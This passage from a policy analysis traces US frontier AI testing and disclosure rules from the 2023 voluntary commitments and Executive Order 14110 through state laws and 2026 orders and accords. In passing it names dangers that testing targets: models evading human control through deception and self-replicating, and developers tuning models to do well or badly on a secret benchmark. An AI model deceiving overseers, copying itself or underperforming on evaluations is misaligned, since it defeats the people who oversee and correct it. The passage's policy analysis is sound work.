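- harm to society, for example through biased or discriminatory outputs.

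The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limitations, the safety evaluations they had conducted and the results of adversarial testing. The reports would include dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Each company decides what is responsible to publish, though some exception is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack could help another attacker.

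The White House's announcement said the testing would take place "before their release" (quoted in CNAS, 2023). The promises therefore covered three of the four elements: testing before release, by outsiders as well as staff, for dangerous capabilities. The companies did not specify any result that would stop a release, so a company could find dangerous capabilities, publish a report on them and still release the model without breaking its word. They also did not promise audits, although Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits two months earlier.

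The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any that had already been released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company did not have to report on a new model that only matched GPT-4. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering mostly the same issues came into force. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

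### Section 4.2 of the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed government officials, as executive orders usually do, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* points out that the order also placed direct obligations on private companies. The legal basis for these obligations was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence.

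Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from reaching these abilities, and ARC's team had taken the same view of trained refusals.

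The order directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for which models were covered. Until it did, the order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Companies above it had to report the following on an ongoing basis:

1. training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
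2. who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
3. the model's results in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as adding safeguards that improved the results.

A separate duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The duty did not require a licence, but it gave the government some of the information that Microsoft had hoped licensing data centres would provide.

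For the third item, the order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to produce guidance on red teaming within 270 days. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to submit the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication or propagation.

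The order did not require an outside tester. Its definition of red teaming mentioned dedicated teams that often work with developers, and a company's own staff could fill that role. During the interim period, companies had to report only tests they had already conducted, so the duty did not require them to test. NIST's guidance would have covered how to test, but section 4.2 still referred to reporting results and did not expressly order anyone to run tests.

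The order also did not require a passing result. Section 4.2 set no minimum score or waiting period, and the order gave the Commerce Department no power to delay a launch. In January 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, described a stronger requirement. He told an interviewer that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release, and that "companies need to meet that bar", as Carrier Management (2024) reported.

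### Where the four dangers came from

All four dangers on the interim list have counterparts in the July commitments and in the testing of GPT-4.

| Interim list in the order | July 2023 commitments | Earlier test of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons for non-state actors | Lower barriers to developing or acquiring weapons | Weapons experts compared GPT-4 with search engines |
| Finding software flaws and developing attacks | Help with finding and exploiting flaws | Cybersecurity experts tried it on both |
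| Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events | System interaction and tool use | A red teamer connected it to chemistry tools and ordered a compound |
| Self-replication or propagation | Models that copy themselves | ARC gave it a server and some money |

The commitments and the order list these dangers in the same sequence, and the same White House issued both within about three months. The order's drafters very likely worked from the commitments, although the order does not cite them as the source of its list. The drafters left the fifth subject, bias and discrimination, out of the test results that companies had to report.

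The link from the commitments back to GPT-4 is weaker. Testers had examined GPT-4 for all four dangers, and the commitments' wording for the third closely resembles the title of a section in the GPT-4 System Card, "Interactions with other systems". Officials could have listed weapons and hacking without reading the card, because fears about both were common. The third and fourth dangers are less obvious choices, so the resemblance there is better evidence of influence, although the commitments don't cite the card.

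### Did METR put replication on the list?

On an undated recruitment page, METR writes that "thanks to our work, it's now taken for granted" that developers should test for autonomous replication, and it gives the White House commitments as an example.

The timing and the people involved support the claim. When the seven companies made their promises, ARC's trial of GPT-4 was the best-known attempt to test for replication, and at least four of the companies already knew about this kind of test. OpenAI and Anthropic had both let ARC test a model before release. Microsoft had cited those tests in its May blueprint, and Altman had used self-replication as his example of a test at the Senate hearing that month. Google DeepMind staff had helped write "Model evaluation for extreme risks", which lists a similar ability.

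The concern about self-replication could also have come from computer security. Security specialists have worried about programs that copy themselves since at least 1988, when the Morris worm spread to thousands of computers. The order adds the word "propagation", which is their usual term for how a worm spreads. An official with that background could have thought of self-replication without having heard of ARC. The commitments also mention only copying, which was one part of what ARC tested for.

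The method comes more from security practice than from ARC. People in security used the term "red teaming" long before anyone applied it to language models. The commitments also include paying outsiders who report flaws, as software companies already did, and protecting the weights from theft by insiders.

The commitments name one outside document, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as an example of the shared standards companies might adopt. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) notes that NIST had released it six months earlier. The framework recommends regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, so it is a plausible source for the general expectation of outside testing. But NIST wrote it for all kinds of AI systems, and it does not list catastrophic abilities to test for.

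METR's claim is therefore probably right about this item, since neither security practice nor the NIST framework is as good an explanation for testing a language model for self-replication. But the commitments don't mention ARC, and METR's page cites no document or participant to support the claim. There is even less reason to credit METR with the rest of the testing programme, because the promise to use independent experts in many fields looks more like what OpenAI had already done with DALL-E 2 and GPT-4.

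### A survey, a draft rule and a revocation

The Commerce Department began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In a fact sheet quoted in the law firm Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024), the White House said the administration had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results".

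In September 2024 the department proposed to make the reports regular. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) referred to the January survey as a pilot. Under the draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), reporting would work as follows:

1. Each quarter, a company would email the department if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one in the next six months.
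2. The department would send questions about the company's training, security and red-team results.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer.
4. It would have 14 days to complete any incomplete answers, and seven days to answer follow-up questions.

The department expected this to take the companies about 5,000 hours a year in total. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters at the time. It also estimated that the threshold for models was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so the red-team reports would mostly have covered models that didn't exist yet.

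The draft did not tie the reports to a model's launch. Suppose Heron is above the threshold, and its developer finishes training it in March, brings in outside testers in June and launches it on 1 July. The company notifies the department by 15 April and answers its questions in May, before the outside testing starts. The test results go in the next quarterly report, due on 15 July, and the company then has up to 30 days to answer questions about them. The government might not see the results until August, more than a month after the launch.

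The law behind the rule helps explain this schedule. It required the department to justify the reports by the needs of the defence industry, so the department said the government had to know whether models were reliable enough for military equipment, how well companies protected them, and whether enemies could misuse them. A quarterly survey is enough for that purpose, but not for deciding whether a particular model should go on sale.

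The answers would also have been confidential, because the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. This would have made it safer for a company to be frank about dangerous results, but outside researchers couldn't have checked its account, and the public couldn't have found out whether the government had responded.

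The rule never took effect. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, calling the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation, according to CIO Dive. The January 2024 survey is the only round of reports known to have resulted from the order's requirement to disclose test results.

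In August 2024 NIST's AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would let it test major new models before and after their release. Section 4.2 had not provided for the government to run its own tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company. Microsoft, Google and xAI later agreed to government testing too.

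### Disclosure laws in California and New York

After the revocation, states began to require some of the same information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. By the time they launch a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the extent to which they used third-party evaluators.

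A company can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider tested the model. The law may still encourage outside testing, since few companies would want to disclose that they had none. These summaries are public, unlike the federal reports, though companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Large developers must also regularly summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which partly addresses METR's complaint that rules about release come too late.

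New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was close to requiring models to pass a safety evaluation before release, although the developer would have made the first judgement of the risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. New York still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

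In December 2025 Trump signed an order that seeks to counter state regulation of AI, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some states have still gone beyond disclosure, and Illinois, for example, requires annual audits.

### Up to 30 days with the government

By mid-2026 the Trump administration also wanted to see frontier models before release. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers, and officials began to consider government review of such models. An early draft of an executive order would have made this review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, but the order Trump signed on 2 June made it voluntary.

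*Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), consulting other officials, uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners.

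The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the developer keeps improving the model in the meantime, the government will have tested an earlier version than the public gets, as ARC did with GPT-4.

| | Order 14110, section 4.2 (2023) | Order 14409, section 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Must developers take part?** | Yes | No |
| **What does the government get?** | Information, including the results of companies' own tests | Access to the model |
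| **Which dangers matter?** | Biological weapons, hacking, tool use and self-replication, until NIST issued guidance | Hacking |
| **Which models?** | Those above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biology | Those above a classified benchmark |
| **Can the government refuse a launch?** | No | No, and the order says it authorises no licensing requirement |

Giving the government access to a model is an improvement on relying on the company's own account of its tests, because the government can look for things the company missed. But the 2026 order covers only one kind of danger, and developers can decline to take part. The order does not mention replication, the ability ARC tested for first.

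An earlier draft had given the government 90 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the reduction a "game changer" because developers could now comply "without delaying new model releases", as Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports. Developers could prepare for a launch while the government reviews the model, which removes a strong commercial reason to refuse. But if a serious problem is found near the end of the review, they would have little time to fix it without postponing the launch.

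Some lawyers doubt that the process is as voluntary as it looks. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the order as an attempt to get a result similar to mandatory approval through voluntary participation. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies it was in conflict with. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic was challenging in court.

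The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Evidently, the government can pressure a developer heavily even without a licensing law. But under a licensing law, the developer would at least know what it had to show and have a decision it could appeal. Informal pressure gives the government some of a licensing agency's power without those protections, and it doesn't ensure that officials will act on the next dangerous model.

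The administration has not published the framework, so how it works in practice is hard to judge. Officials finalised it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner wrote on 13 October that it was still unpublished. He listed basic open questions, including which models it covers and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. The answer to the second question could affect the British institute's testing.

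*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Large companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Developers who knew the benchmark's questions could train their models to do well or badly on them, which is a good reason to keep the questions secret but a much weaker reason to hide the rules of the process. A small developer needs those rules to take part at all.

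Congress could replace the voluntary process with a requirement. The Congressional Research Service lists a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies' promise of external audits goes beyond the July 2023 commitments, which offered only external red teaming. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

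Two months later, the companies were still agreeing on when to start. They met administration officials on 3 December and settled on several dates, which the White House announced and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
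| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, partly to keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards, so at first an auditor may have no agreed standard to check against. The companies will write the standards themselves and choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Auditors could still do useful work, especially if they publish their findings and can examine a company's systems as the embedded evaluators at Anthropic do. The schedule announced in December sets no date for publishing an audit, and none of its steps is a condition for launching a model.
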